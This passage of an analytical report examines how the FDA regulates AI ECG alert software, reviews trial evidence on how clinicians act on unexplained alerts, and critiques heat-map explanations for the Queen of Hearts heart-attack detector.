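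An explanation of each result would be most useful if it helped the doctor tell the 14 true alerts from the 86 false ones. The FDA did not require Viz.ai to show that any explanation could do this, and relied instead on the follow-up test. An ultrasound scan settles most cases whatever the reason for the alert, and about seven scans are needed for each patient found. This approach makes sense when the follow-up test is cheap and safe, but less so when it is riskier or less conclusive.

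### How the FDA dealt with over-reliance

The FDA listed four risks for the class: wrong treatment or diagnosis after a false result, errors from a model that is biased or fails to generalise, use with unsupported patients or equipment, and over-reliance on the output when deciding about follow-up. It assigned countermeasures to each, choosing human factors assessment and labelling for over-reliance. None of the countermeasures was an explanation of the result.

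The special control on human factors requires the maker to assess the risk that intended users will misinterpret the output. Viz.ai tested 16 clinical users in two scenarios, and none made a use error. All showed that they understood the device's purpose and its alert, and all said they would not rely on it to make a diagnosis. Fifteen acknowledged the alert and then reviewed the ECG.

A study like this can reveal a confusing screen or a badly worded alert, but it is too small to rule out fairly common mistakes. If one user in six misread the result, a study of 16 people would still have about a one in twenty chance of finding no misreadings.

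The study also measured what people understood and intended, but over-reliance depends on what they do. A cardiologist who says in a test session that she would never diagnose from an alert may still order fewer scans for patients with no alert after months of correct results from the software. The study could not detect that change because it covered two scenarios and had no comparison group working without the software. It also could not show whether alerts led to more diagnoses. Answering those questions takes trials in real clinics, which researchers have since run for alerts about low ejection fraction.

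All the study participants were cardiologists, although the software could also alert other doctors. The FDA acknowledged this and judged the study "likely adequate", since other doctors would probably refer flagged patients more readily. That reasoning is plausible for patients with an alert, but it does not cover a family doctor who sees no alert for a breathless patient and feels reassured. Family doctors are also less able than cardiologists to read the ECG themselves.

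The warnings in the labelling are the other countermeasure, and their content is right. They can work only if people read them when making a decision, and the FDA did not ask Viz.ai to test whether people do.

### The class since 2023

Competitors quickly entered the new class. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380*, a spring 2026 listing, includes twelve devices: five for low ejection fraction, two for pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries to the lungs), and one each for HCM, coronary artery disease, atrial fibrillation risk, high blood pressure and cardiac amyloidosis. The same special controls apply to all twelve, so the FDA has not required an explanation of individual results for any of them.

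The FDA has applied the definition more broadly over time. The definition excludes software that detects rhythm disturbances, but Tempus obtained clearance in the class for software that predicts who may develop atrial fibrillation rather than detecting it. The FDA's reliance on the next test is less convincing for this software, since no test done at the time can confirm whether a patient will develop the rhythm later. For coronary disease, the FDA's *Product Classification* allows an output on the "presence, absence, or likelihood" of disease, although under the special controls, users should not treat a missing alert as proof of absence.

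The FDA cleared Pathwai's EchoNext in June 2026 under the same product code as Viz HCM, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K260332*. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Takeaway*, reports that EchoNext looks for structural heart disease and reaches doctors through OpenEvidence, a service that many use to search medical literature. Structural heart disease includes valve disease, weak or thickened heart muscle and other faults, so "a single condition" now covers several diseases. An unexplained alert is therefore less informative, because it does not tell the doctor which fault to look for.

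The clearance of Tempus ECG-PH on 21 August 2026 shows how little a device in this class has to display. The software looks for pulmonary hypertension in people aged 40 or over who have symptoms such as breathlessness. According to the FDA's clearance summary (2026), it checks the quality of the ECG and computes a risk score from the trace and the patient's age and sex. It returns only "Elevated PH Risk Detected" or "Elevated PH Risk Not Detected", or reports that it cannot classify the recording.

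Tempus does not show clinicians the score because it is uncalibrated and many doctors would read it as a probability. As a result, a patient just above the threshold looks the same as one far above it. The software has no screen of its own and passes its result to the hospital's record system, so whether a warning appears next to the result depends on another company's software. Tempus's earlier software for low ejection fraction also gives only a binary output, according to the company's announcement on Business Wire.

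Tempus compensates by limiting how doctors use the software. They should not start treatment because of the result, repeat the test within twelve months, or use the result alone to justify right heart catheterisation, in which a specialist threads a tube into the heart to measure pressure. The software takes the date of the patient's last prediction as an input, which would let it enforce the twelve-month limit.

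The accuracy figures show why the warning about catheterisation matters. Tempus tested the software on 1,016 ECGs from three US sites and reported a sensitivity of 87.9% and a specificity of 71.5%. Anumana's competing software, which the FDA (2026) cleared in March, had a sensitivity of 73.0% and a specificity of 74.4% on records from five health systems. The table applies each maker's figures to 10,000 people at the prevalence the maker assumed. The counts are rounded. The table also includes the Apple Watch's high-blood-pressure notice, which the FDA cleared in the same class.

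| Device | With the condition | Found | Missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viz HCM | 20 | 14 | 6 | 86 | 13.7% |
| Anumana, pulmonary hypertension | 440 | 320 | 120 | 2,450 | 11.5% |
| Tempus ECG-PH | 560 | 490 | 70 | 2,690 | 15.5% |
| Apple hypertension notice | 3,140 | 1,290 | 1,850 | 530 | 70.9% |

Viz HCM and Tempus ECG-PH have similar positive predictive values, but Viz HCM flags one person in 100 and Tempus ECG-PH flags almost one in three. A clinic would therefore need far more capacity to scan everyone with a Tempus alert. Tempus's headline sensitivity also overstates how well the software does its stated job of detecting lung-artery pressures above 20 mmHg, because it counts only patients with pressures of at least 25. Sensitivity was 82.7% when patients between those values were included. The study also left out patients whose ultrasound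 results were neither clearly normal nor clearly abnormal, unless a catheter measurement resolved the diagnosis, and any test does worst on these patients.

Tempus disclosed that 96% of its training ECGs came from White patients and 2% from Black patients. In the test set, 18% of patients were Black, and the software's sensitivity for them was 90.1%, slightly higher than for White patients. Its specificity for them was 66.7%, but that figure is based on only 42 Black patients without the disease. The disclosure is useful to a hospital with many Black patients, which can run its own check before relying on the alerts.

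The FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan for each pulmonary hypertension device. Tempus may retrain its model on old and new data and add support for more ECG machines if it retests the software and updates the labelling. Anumana must add at least 10% new data to its validation set for each update. A retrained model may flag different patients than the previous version did. Users will learn the new model's average accuracy but not why a particular patient's result has changed.

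### Notices on smartwatches

In September 2025 the FDA cleared Apple's hypertension notice, which is meant for people with no medical training, as substantially equivalent to Viz HCM, a prescription device for clinicians. The FDA accepted that the special controls written for Viz HCM could deal with this change of reader. The watch uses light to follow the pulse through the skin, and the software looks for patterns of high blood pressure over 30 days. In the study published with the clearance (FDA, 2025), it detected 41.2% of people with high blood pressure and correctly left 92.3% of the others unflagged. In a two-year follow-up, this second figure, the specificity, fell to 86.4%, so about one in seven people without the condition got a false notice. Two older kinds of watch software, irregular rhythm notices and ECG apps, have their own device classes. The special controls that the FDA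 (2023) applied to irregular rhythm notices include "Guidance on interpretation of any results". Makers of ECG apps must show that the app records a trace good enough to analyse and must report the accuracy of its detection algorithm (*21 C.F.R. § 870.2345*). Neither the hypertension controls nor the irregular-rhythm controls require the maker to tell wearers what in their pulse led to the notice. Few wearers could judge such an explanation, but they can check a hypertension notice at home with a blood pressure cuff. Checking an irregular-rhythm notice takes an ECG and a doctor to read it.

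## ECG alerts for a weak heart: what clinicians did with them

Viz.ai did not have to test whether its alerts changed patients' care, but researchers have tested this in randomised trials of alerts for another condition, low ejection fraction. The first trial began in 2019, four years before the FDA created the device class.

### A sign that cardiologists cannot name

A heart has a low ejection fraction if each beat pushes out less than 50% of the blood in its main chamber, according to Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice*. The FDA-cleared software products look for 40% or less. The trials mostly counted diagnoses at 50% or below, so they include milder cases. Doctors can treat the condition, but many people who have it feel well and never get the ultrasound scan that would reveal it.

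Damaged or stretched heart muscle conducts electricity a little differently, which can leave faint changes across the twelve leads of an ECG, even though the ECG does not measure how much blood the heart moves. Cardiologists know some coarse signs that often accompany a weak heart, such as the marks of an old heart attack. According to the FDA's summary, engineers paired ECGs and ultrasound scans from 93,722 Mayo Clinic patients for the Anumana product, and 11% of those patients had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. A model can learn from such pairs to combine many small differences, each too slight for a person to notice.

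This makes the result hard to explain. A heat map can show which part of the trace influenced the result, but not what about that part mattered or why it is associated with a weak heart. The explanation is also hard to check, because a cardiologist who has never learned the sign cannot tell a sensible highlight from a spurious one. In the FDA's summary of the Tempus product, the maker describes the software as extracting "otherwise unavailable information" from ECGs.

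An ultrasound scan may not settle whether an alert was right. *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (2019), which introduced Mayo Clinic's model, reports that among people whose hearts were pumping normally, those the model had flagged later developed a weak heart at about four times the rate of the others. Some of the model's false alarms may therefore have been early warnings.

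### The EAGLE trial

Mayo Clinic researchers tested the alerts in primary care between August 2019 and March 2020 and reported the trial in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021). They randomised 120 care teams so that each clinician would have the tool for all their patients or for none. The teams included 181 clinicians with access to the results and 177 without, and 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure had an ECG in their ordinary care. The researchers counted new diagnoses of low ejection fraction within 90 days.

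*Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) describes four months of drafting and testing the report clinicians would see, with staff from primary care, cardiology, emergency medicine and anaesthesia. A negative report called for no action, and a positive one suggested an ultrasound scan. A positive result also triggered an email. If the clinician did nothing, weekly reminders followed, according to *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*.

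The report included a short description of the algorithm and a phone number for questions, which is transparency about the device. None of these accounts mentions what in the patient's trace led to the result. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* describes clinicians receiving a probability, while other accounts describe only a positive or negative result, but a probability would not have explained the result either.

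| | Usual care | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All patients: had an ultrasound scan | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| All patients: new diagnosis | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Flagged patients: had an ultrasound scan | 38.1% | 49.6% |
| Flagged patients: new diagnosis | 14.5% | 19.5% |

The software flagged 6% of patients. In the usual-care group it ran without alerting clinicians, so the researchers could compare flagged patients in the two groups. For every 100 flagged patients, the alerts led to about 11 or 12 extra scans and 5 extra diagnoses. If every diagnosis came from a scan, just under four in ten scans of flagged patients showed a weak heart in both groups, so the extra scans showed one about as often as the scans clinicians would have ordered anyway.

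Clinicians did sometimes act on unexplained alerts, but half of the flagged patients in the alert group had no scan. The overall gain was one more diagnosis for every 200 patients, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.01 to 1.61, is consistent with almost no effect.

EAGLE could not show whether an explanation would have raised the scanning rate. Its two groups differed in the result, advice, email and reminders all at once, so even the effect of the reminders alone is unknown. Testing the effect of an explanation would have required a third group of teams that received the same alerts with reasons attached.

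### Who acted on the alerts, and why others did not

*Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* (Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues, 2022) compared clinicians in the alert group who usually followed the advice with those who usually did not. "High adopters" ordered a scan at least 64.3% of the time that the software recommended one, according to Cardiovascular Business. They were twice as likely to diagnose a low ejection fraction. Clinicians who scan more flagged patients will naturally find more weak hearts, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

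Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool* reports that high adopters tended to have less experience with medically complex patients, while age, sex, years in practice and number of patients made no significant difference. Fierce Biotech's *Mayo Clinic AI study finds early adopters catch more heart disease* reports that nurse practitioners and physician assistants were more often high adopters than physicians. Clinicians with more experience of complex patients may have ignored alerts they could see were irrelevant, or they may have trusted their own reading of the patient too much, and the comparison does not show which.

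Interviews give some idea. Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, spoke to 29 clinicians from the five teams that had followed the advice most and the five that had followed it least. The two sets of teams raised much the same points. Their objections fell mostly into these groups:

- The alert ignored what they knew about the patient. One clinician began to disregard alerts after the first few concerned people with known heart disease, and another received one for a patient with end-stage liver failure.
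- It came at the wrong time and place. The result arrived by email, outside the patient's record and often between visits, so acting on it could mean an extra half-hour phone call.
- It was unclear who should act. Primary care staff received results from ECGs that emergency or surgical teams had ordered.
- The scan might not be worth it. One clinician put the cost of a scan with a normal result at several thousand dollars, and others wanted evidence that finding the condition early helps patients in the long run.

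Clinicians mentioned the lack of explanations mainly in connection with patients. Some found it awkward to phone a patient with an unexpected result they could not explain, and one objected to telling a patient about possible heart failure "because a computer said so". Even here, Barry and colleagues list the lack of explainability as one of three difficulties, along with the unexpectedness of the result and the lack of guidance on false positives. When suggesting improvements, the clinicians asked for better evidence, smoother workflow, clear responsibility and help in talking to patients, but not for explanations based on the ECG trace.

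Evidence from twenty-nine people at one institution cannot settle the question, and people seldom ask for a feature they have never seen. After receiving the email, clinicians rarely opened the report in the patient's record, so an explanation placed there would have reached few of them.

### Later trials

Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, repeated the experiment on 13,631 hospital inpatients in Taiwan whose doctors were not cardiologists. The software labelled each ECG high or low risk, and for half of the patients a high-risk label triggered an on-screen alert. Within 30 days, doctors had newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the other group.

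The alerts did not increase scanning. Among high-risk patients, doctors scanned 231 of 629 in the alert group (37%) and 248 of 583 in the other group (43%). However, 34% of the scans in the alert group found a weak heart, compared with 20% in the other group. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the alerts made doctors more selective. But every flagged patient carried the same label, so doctors could not have used the alert to choose among them. They must have relied on something else, such as symptoms, which the researchers did not record, or cardiologists' advice. Doctors consulted cardiologists for 29.3% of high-risk patients in the alert group and 23.5% in the other group, but Tsai and colleagues looked at consultations only after seeing the other results.

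A bigger weakness is that the researchers changed the trial's design. They originally planned to enrol 84,000 patients at several hospitals and count ejection fractions of 35% or less over 90 days. They updated the public register in October 2024, more than a year after the last patients joined. They disclosed this and gave reasons, but a reader cannot rule out that the results influenced the choice of outcome.

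Tsai and colleagues do not describe any explanation of why a particular ECG triggered an alert, and they acknowledge that clinicians have to weigh "black-box" advice against their own judgement. The comparison was again between an alert and no alert.

A randomised trial of 1,232 pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria also reported more diagnoses, but it provides little evidence about clinicians' choices. Screening with a digital stethoscope and AI analysis of ECGs found a weak heart in 4.1% of the women, compared with 2.0% under usual care, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*. The protocol required an ultrasound scan at the start for everyone in the screened group, so the scans alone could have produced much of the difference, whatever the software displayed.

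Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pooled the three trials in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. They estimated that alerts raise new diagnoses by 36% (confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one more for every 204 people screened, with no clear change in the number of scans. They rate the certainty of the finding on diagnoses as high in the text but low in a table. The low rating is easier to defend, since clinicians knew which patients had alerts and the trials used different cut-offs and follow-up periods. The paper also gives EAGLE's positive predictive value as about 19.5%, but that figure is the share of all flagged patients who received a diagnosis, including the half who had no scan.

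More diagnoses do not necessarily lead to better health. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither the American nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to show a benefit to patients. In Tsai and colleagues' trial, 30-day death rates were almost identical, at 4.3% with alerts and 4.5% without.

The strongest evidence on patients' health comes from an alert for risk of death, not a weak heart. Lin and colleagues, in a 2024 trial in Taiwan, used software that estimates this risk from the ECG. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the trial individually randomised 15,965 patients under 39 physicians. In the alert group, the physician received a report and a warning message when the software judged a patient's risk high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the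 alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Most of the reduction was among high-risk patients, whose death rate was about 31% lower in the alert group (confidence interval 10% to 47%).

A warning about the risk of death does not name a disease or a next test, so it gives a doctor less to go on than an alert about a weak heart. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* does not mention any explanation of what in the ECG trace suggested danger. Physicians apparently improved their patients' chances of survival without one, perhaps by examining them sooner or watching them more closely. But the review reports that several of the trial's authors had financial interests in the system, and that cardiac deaths among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, a drop so steep that it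 probably reflects a small number of deaths. The control group received no warning, so the trial could not show whether explaining the warnings would have helped further.

### What the FDA accepted for the cleared products

Four companies have software cleared for detecting low ejection fraction, with public test results. Unlike the others, Eko's reads a single-lead ECG and, when available, heart sounds from a digital stethoscope. Innolitics' *Bunkerhill ECG-EF* (2025) and the Innolitics page on Eko's tool reproduce the FDA documents for those two products. The last column of the table applies each maker's sensitivity and specificity to a population in which 3% have the condition, the bottom of the 3% to 6% prevalence range that Tsai and colleagues cite for a weak heart without symptoms.

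| Product | Cleared | Patients analysed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value in the study | Same, if 3% have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anumana | September 2023 | 13,960 | 84.5% | 83.6% | 30.5% | 14% |
| Eko | March 2024 | 3,149 | 74.7% | 77.5% | 25.7% | 9% |
| Tempus | July 2025 | 14,924 | 86% | 83% | 38% | 14% |
| Bunkerhill | September 2025 | 15,994 | 82.7% | 83.2% | 37.2% | 13% |

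Anumana, Tempus and Bunkerhill ran their software on stored ECGs from patients who had also had an ultrasound scan. This is an easy way to measure accuracy, but doctors usually have a reason to order a scan, so these patients were more likely to have a weak heart than people who come in for a routine ECG. Anumana's study also did not exclude patients with known heart failure, although the software is most useful for undiagnosed people. The software's quality check rejected 2,040 of 16,000 records, about one in eight, so a clinic should expect a fair number of ECGs to come back without a result.

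Eko's study was prospective and ran at several sites, according to a company statement that Barbella (2024) reports. A prospective study avoids some of the problems of stored records, but this one also measured only whether the software agreed with the scan, not what clinicians did after seeing the result.

The clinical evidence in all four summaries is of this kind. The special controls that these products share with Viz HCM do not require a trial of whether alerts change care. Anumana also lists human factors testing, and Tempus lists a usability assessment and a search of FDA databases for use errors. The FDA's summary for Anumana does not mention EAGLE, published two years earlier, which tested a Mayo Clinic algorithm on 22,641 patients.

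EAGLE would have been an imperfect guide to the cleared product anyway. Its software flagged 6% of patients. Anumana's has a specificity of about 84%, measured in patients who were sent for a scan. Unless it does better in healthier patients, it would flag about 16% of people who do not have the condition. Clinicians could then receive nearly three times as many alerts as those in EAGLE, most of them false, and some clinicians in EAGLE lost patience after a few alerts.

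How much patients benefit from the software also depends on whether clinicians follow up on its alerts. Anumana's software flags about 84 of every 100 people with a weak heart. If clinicians scanned only half of those, as they did for flagged patients in EAGLE, the alert would lead to a diagnosis for about 42 people, half as many as a hospital would expect from the sensitivity figure alone.

Regulators have a reasonable case for leaving such trials out of the conditions for clearance. Much of what put clinicians off in EAGLE was local, such as email outside the patient's record, unclear responsibility and bad timing. Anumana, Tempus and Bunkerhill sell software with no screen of its own, so each hospital decides how the alert looks and who receives it. A trial at one hospital might therefore not predict how clinicians behave at another. Counting how many flagged patients go on to have a scan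 after each hospital installs the software would show more directly whether clinicians act on the alerts, but the special controls for this class do not require that either.

The devices from Anumana, Tempus and Eko return only a category or an error message, and Bunkerhill's adds a few words. Its positive result is "High probability of low ejection fraction based on the ECG", although 63 of every 100 patients it flagged in Bunkerhill's own study did not have the condition. A doctor who took "high probability" literally would be misled. Showing the positive predictive value beside the result would do more to prevent this than a heat map. The short route to clearance helps keep outputs this sparse, because each new maker had only to match an earlier product that gives no reasons. Anumana cited Viz HCM as its predicate, and Tempus and Bunkerhill then cited Anumana.

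After clearance, Anumana tested its software in a trial at Duke, the University of Texas Southwestern and three Mayo Clinic sites from June 2024 to May 2025, according to the public register entry in Biotech Hunter's *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software*. Clinicians in the alert group could open the result, with supporting information, from a link in the patient's record. The register lists the trial as terminated, with 11,610 participants. Ahmed and colleagues found no published results when they repeated their search in September 2026.

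In July 2025 the FDA cleared an updated version of Anumana's software on the basis of software and labelling checks. It also cleared a predetermined change control plan, which lets Anumana release a new version after a retrospective study at several centres if at least 20% of the data is new, neither sensitivity nor specificity falls, and at least one of them improves. The company must tell users about each update, but it does not have to check whether clinicians act on the new version's alerts.

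## Queen of Hearts: a heart-attack detector that offers heat maps

Heat maps are more likely to help with heart attacks than with low ejection fraction, because a blocked artery often changes the ECG in ways that doctors learn to recognise. Low ejection fraction has no known sign that a cardiologist could compare with a heat map. Powerful Medical, a company founded in Bratislava in 2017, sells software called Queen of Hearts that detects the changes caused by a blocked artery. The company also sells a heat-map feature, ECGxplain, that marks the parts of the trace that led to an alert.

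### What a blocked artery does to the ECG

In the most urgent kind of heart attack, a clot blocks an artery that supplies the heart muscle, and the muscle beyond it starts to die. Specialists in a catheterisation laboratory reopen the artery by threading a thin tube into it, and they usually leave a small mesh stent in place. Patients who wait more than 90 minutes for this procedure die at about three times the rate of those treated sooner, according to the American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025).

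Emergency staff rely heavily on the ECG to decide who needs the laboratory at once. The standard sign is a raised ST segment. This segment is the part of the trace between the sharp spike and the final hump, and it normally lies level with the baseline. Doctors call a heart attack with this sign a STEMI. When they suspect one, they "activate" the laboratory, which can mean calling in a team at night.

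About half of blocked arteries do not meet the standard ST-elevation criteria, and 25% to 40% of activations for suspected STEMI are false, according to Powerful Medical's product page, *Detect STEMI and OMI with Queen of Hearts™ AI ECG*. Some blockages produce an unusually large final hump instead of a raised ST segment. Thickened heart muscle, inflammation of the sac around the heart and a harmless variant called benign early repolarisation can all raise the ST segment when no artery is blocked.

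Queen of Hearts is a neural network that the company trained to tell blocked arteries from these mimics. The correct answers for training came from blood tests and angiography, an X-ray of the arteries, so the model did not simply learn to copy doctors' readings of the ECG.

According to Powerful Medical's *OMI AI ECG Model Instructions for Use* (2025), written for European users of version 1.0, the software returns either "Occlusion myocardial infarction", with the word "acute", or "Not occlusion myocardial infarction". It displays the ECG it analysed alongside the result. The product page advertises further outputs, including a percentage for each type of heart attack and the heat map.

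The company tested version 1.0 on 3,991 ECGs from 2,785 patients at three US sites and one in Europe. It flagged 851 of the 1,152 ECGs from patients with a blocked artery, a sensitivity of 73.9% (confidence interval 70.1% to 77.6%). It wrongly flagged 158 of the other 2,839, a specificity of 94.4%. Eighty-four per cent of its alerts were correct, partly because 29% of the ECGs came from patients with a blocked artery. If 5% of an emergency department's chest-pain patients had one, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 37 true alerts and 53 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 41% of alerts would be correct.

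The company warns in the instructions that sensitivity may be lower in Black patients and in people whose spike lasts 120 milliseconds or more, including those with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's wiring. It gives no figures for these groups, so an emergency doctor can't judge how much caution is needed. The company claims robust performance in patients with left bundle branch block on its product page. A later version may have improved, but the page gives no figure for that group either.

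### How software computes a heat map

ECGxplain gives each of the twelve leads an influence score, according to the company's description of the feature (Hybasek Dzurikova, 2025, *ECGxplain™*). It calculates the score by removing the lead, running the model again and measuring how much the prediction changes. It also shades the background of the trace in blue, with darker blue over the stretches that mattered more.

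The company does not describe how it calculates the shading. Two common methods are to cover part of the trace or to nudge it, and a toy model that uses one beat on one lead is enough to show how they work. Suppose the model's score is:

score = 0.1 + 0.3 × (height of the ST segment, up to a maximum of 2) + 0.02 × (height of the final hump)

Heights are in millimetres on ECG paper. One patient's ST segment is 3 mm above the baseline and the final hump is 10 mm tall. The ST segment counts as 2 because of the cap, so the score is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.9.

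The software covers a part of the trace by replacing it with a flat line at the baseline, then runs the model again and records how far the score falls. It nudges a part by calculating how fast the score would change if that part were very slightly higher. With a real network, it can do this for every point in a single calculation, using the same mathematics that adjusted the network's settings during training.

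| Part of the beat | Height | Score after covering it | Fall in score | Change in score per mm of nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First small bump | 1 mm | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharp spike | 10 mm | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| ST segment | 3 mm | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Final hump | 10 mm | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The last step is to turn the numbers into colours. Covering makes the ST segment dark blue and the hump pale blue. Nudging leaves the ST segment blank and colours only the hump.

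Both results are correct. The raised ST segment accounts for most of the score, but it is already past the cap, so making it slightly higher changes nothing. Covering the segment measures the effect of removing the elevation, while nudging it measures the effect of a slight change. A doctor looking at a blue patch cannot tell which of these it represents and, unlike the reader here, has no formula to check it against.

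### Why a sensible-looking heat map proves little

As with detecting weak hearts, a blue patch over the ST segment doesn't show what about the segment affected the model's output. The model might have responded to the segment's height, slope or length, or to a burst of interference there. A doctor will tend to assume the model used the feature she learned to look for in training, and she can't tell from the heat map if she is wrong.

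Removing one lead at a time has a further problem specific to ECGs, because the leads overlap. The six limb leads contain only two independent measurements; lead III, for example, is lead II minus lead I. A blockage affecting the bottom of the heart typically raises the ST segment in three of these leads. If the model needs the sign in only one of them, removing any single lead barely changes the prediction, and all three get low influence scores even though together they decided the result. Hybasek Dzurikova tells clinicians that a lead without a score had little or no effect. That is true when only that lead is removed, but a clinician could easily conclude that the lead looks normal.

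Removing a lead can also create an ECG unlike any the model should receive. The company does not say what the software puts in the lead's place. If it uses a flat line, the result resembles an ECG with a flat, disconnected lead, and under the European instructions, users should not analyse such recordings. The influence score might then partly reflect the model's response to an unusual input.

For an emergency doctor, the most serious weakness of a heat map is that it can look right when the alert is wrong. Suppose the patient in the toy example is a healthy 25-year-old with benign early repolarisation, whose ST segment has always been 3 mm high. The score is again 0.9, and the heat map is identical to that of a patient with a blocked artery. Conditions that mimic a heart attack change the same part of the trace, so the shading falls where a cardiologist would expect it. The heat map would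 expose a false alarm based on an irrelevant part of the trace, such as the flat stretch between beats.

Hybasek Dzurikova describes the heat map mainly as a feature of positive results. On that description, a doctor would get no heat map when the software misses a blocked artery. In the company's own test, the software missed about a quarter of the ECGs from patients with blocked arteries.

### The US authorisation

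In September 2026 Powerful Medical (2026) announced that the FDA had granted its De Novo request for Queen of Hearts. The company called it the first FDA authorisation of AI that uses an ECG to detect acute heart attacks needing urgent review by a cardiologist. Yesil (2026), in *FDA clears AI to spot hidden heart attacks*, also reported the grant and warned that emergency staff would ignore the software if it raised too many false alarms.

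The class that the FDA created for Viz HCM would have been a poor fit for Queen of Hearts because it excludes diagnostic software. A heart-attack alert can send a patient for an invasive procedure within the hour. The FDA used the De Novo route, which gives Queen of Hearts its own class and special controls.

The FDA does not appear to have published its order or its summary of the evidence, so we don't know what the special controls are or whether ECGxplain is part of the authorised device. The formal order could take years, as it did for the Viz HCM class. The summary may not answer these questions, because the FDA says its public summaries leave out most of the information that applicants may submit.

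The software's sale in Europe, where it already has a CE mark, does not show what the FDA authorised. The company's product page, written before the US grant, says features may vary by region. Even the European instructions for version 1.0 do not mention a heat map. They list four elements on the results screen: the report's number and time, the patient's details, the diagnosis and the ECG. The company may cover ECGxplain in separate instructions for its wider app, PMcardio.

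ECGxplain also comes only with certain subscriptions, and the alert prompts the user to open it. If the American version works the same way, the FDA could hardly rely on the heat map as a safeguard, because a hospital could choose a plan without it and a busy doctor could leave it unopened.

Judging by its decisions on Viz HCM and Sepsis ImmunoScore, the FDA probably did not require a heat map. There is a reasonable argument for treating a heart-attack detector differently, because an explanation that helped doctors reject false alerts would be more useful. Doctors can check a Viz HCM alert with a cheap and safe ultrasound scan. To settle whether a patient has a suspected blockage, they need angiography, which is invasive, and waiting for safer tests means losing heart muscle. But doctors would have little time to study the explanation, which is the FDA's own reason that urgent software cannot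 qualify for the exemption discussed earlier.

The company has published how it expects doctors to use the software. Powerful Medical's *Indications for Use* lists several conditions above a separate heading for Europe, so they appear to be the American ones:

- The patient may be having a heart attack or a related emergency, and a clinician has read the first ECG as showing low or indeterminate risk.
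- Staff use the software alongside standard care in an emergency department or ambulance.
- A negative result does not rule out a heart attack, and staff should not change standard care because of it.
- A qualified cardiology specialist should review the findings, and nobody should base treatment on the software's output alone.

If these are the US terms, the software provides a second check on ECGs that did not alarm anyone. Its result can raise suspicion of a heart attack but cannot justify dropping it. That affects how much of the published evidence applies to American hospitals.

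### The registry of 1,032 activations

The best-known American evidence comes from three hospitals in Boston, Sacramento and Houston. Researchers ran Queen of Hearts on the first ECG of 1,032 patients for whom staff had activated the catheterization laboratory between January 2020 and May 2024. Angiography and blood tests confirmed a heart attack in 601 of them, and the other 431 activations were false.

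The software found 553 of the 601 true cases on the first ECG (92%), and standard triage found 427 (71%). The researchers also reported that false activations fell from 42% to 8%, though these two rates are less directly comparable than they seem.

Both percentages are shares of all 1,032 patients. The 42% is simply the 431 false activations, whatever prompted them. The 8% is the share of patients without a heart attack whose first ECG the software would have flagged. The American College of Cardiology's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* also gives specificity, which allows a fairer comparison based on the first ECG alone:

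| First ECG only | Standard triage | Queen of Hearts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71% | 92% |
| True cases missed, of 601 | 174 | 48 |
| Specificity | 29% | 81% |
| People without a heart attack wrongly flagged, of 431 | about 306 | about 82 |

On this basis the software would have cut false alarms by a factor of nearly four, rather than the reported five. That is still a large difference, but the choice of patients probably exaggerates it. Everyone in the registry had triggered an activation, so the study left out people with chest pain whom staff had correctly judged not to need the laboratory, which makes standard triage look worse than it is. It also left out anyone whom the software would have flagged but staff did not, so some of the software's false alarms were not counted.

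The software analysed the ECGs after the event, so it did not change anyone's care or prevent any false activations. If staff had always followed its first reading, they would have avoided about 349 false activations but turned away 48 people with a real heart attack. In practice they would have repeated the ECG and caught some of the 48, much as they eventually caught the 174 cases that standard triage had missed at first.

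The company's most striking figure is the fall in false activations. American doctors who follow the indications could not use the software to achieve this, because a negative result is not supposed to change care.

The registry better supports using the software as a second look. Even if Queen of Hearts found all 427 cases that standard triage found, it must also have found at least 126 of the 174 (72%) that standard triage missed. The software might have sent these patients to the laboratory sooner. They are a selected group, though, because staff eventually activated the laboratory for all of them. The registry cannot show how the software performs on patients whose heart attacks nobody suspected, or how many false alarms it would raise among the many people with a reassuring first ECG.

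Robert Herman, who led the study, co-founded Powerful Medical and is its chief medical officer. In an accompanying editorial, Mohamad Alkhouli of the Mayo Clinic urged caution because the company had developed the model to detect blocked arteries rather than STEMI, and called for prospective tests in more varied populations. Timothy Henry, the study's senior author, agreed that prospective studies were needed.

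### DIFOCCULT-3

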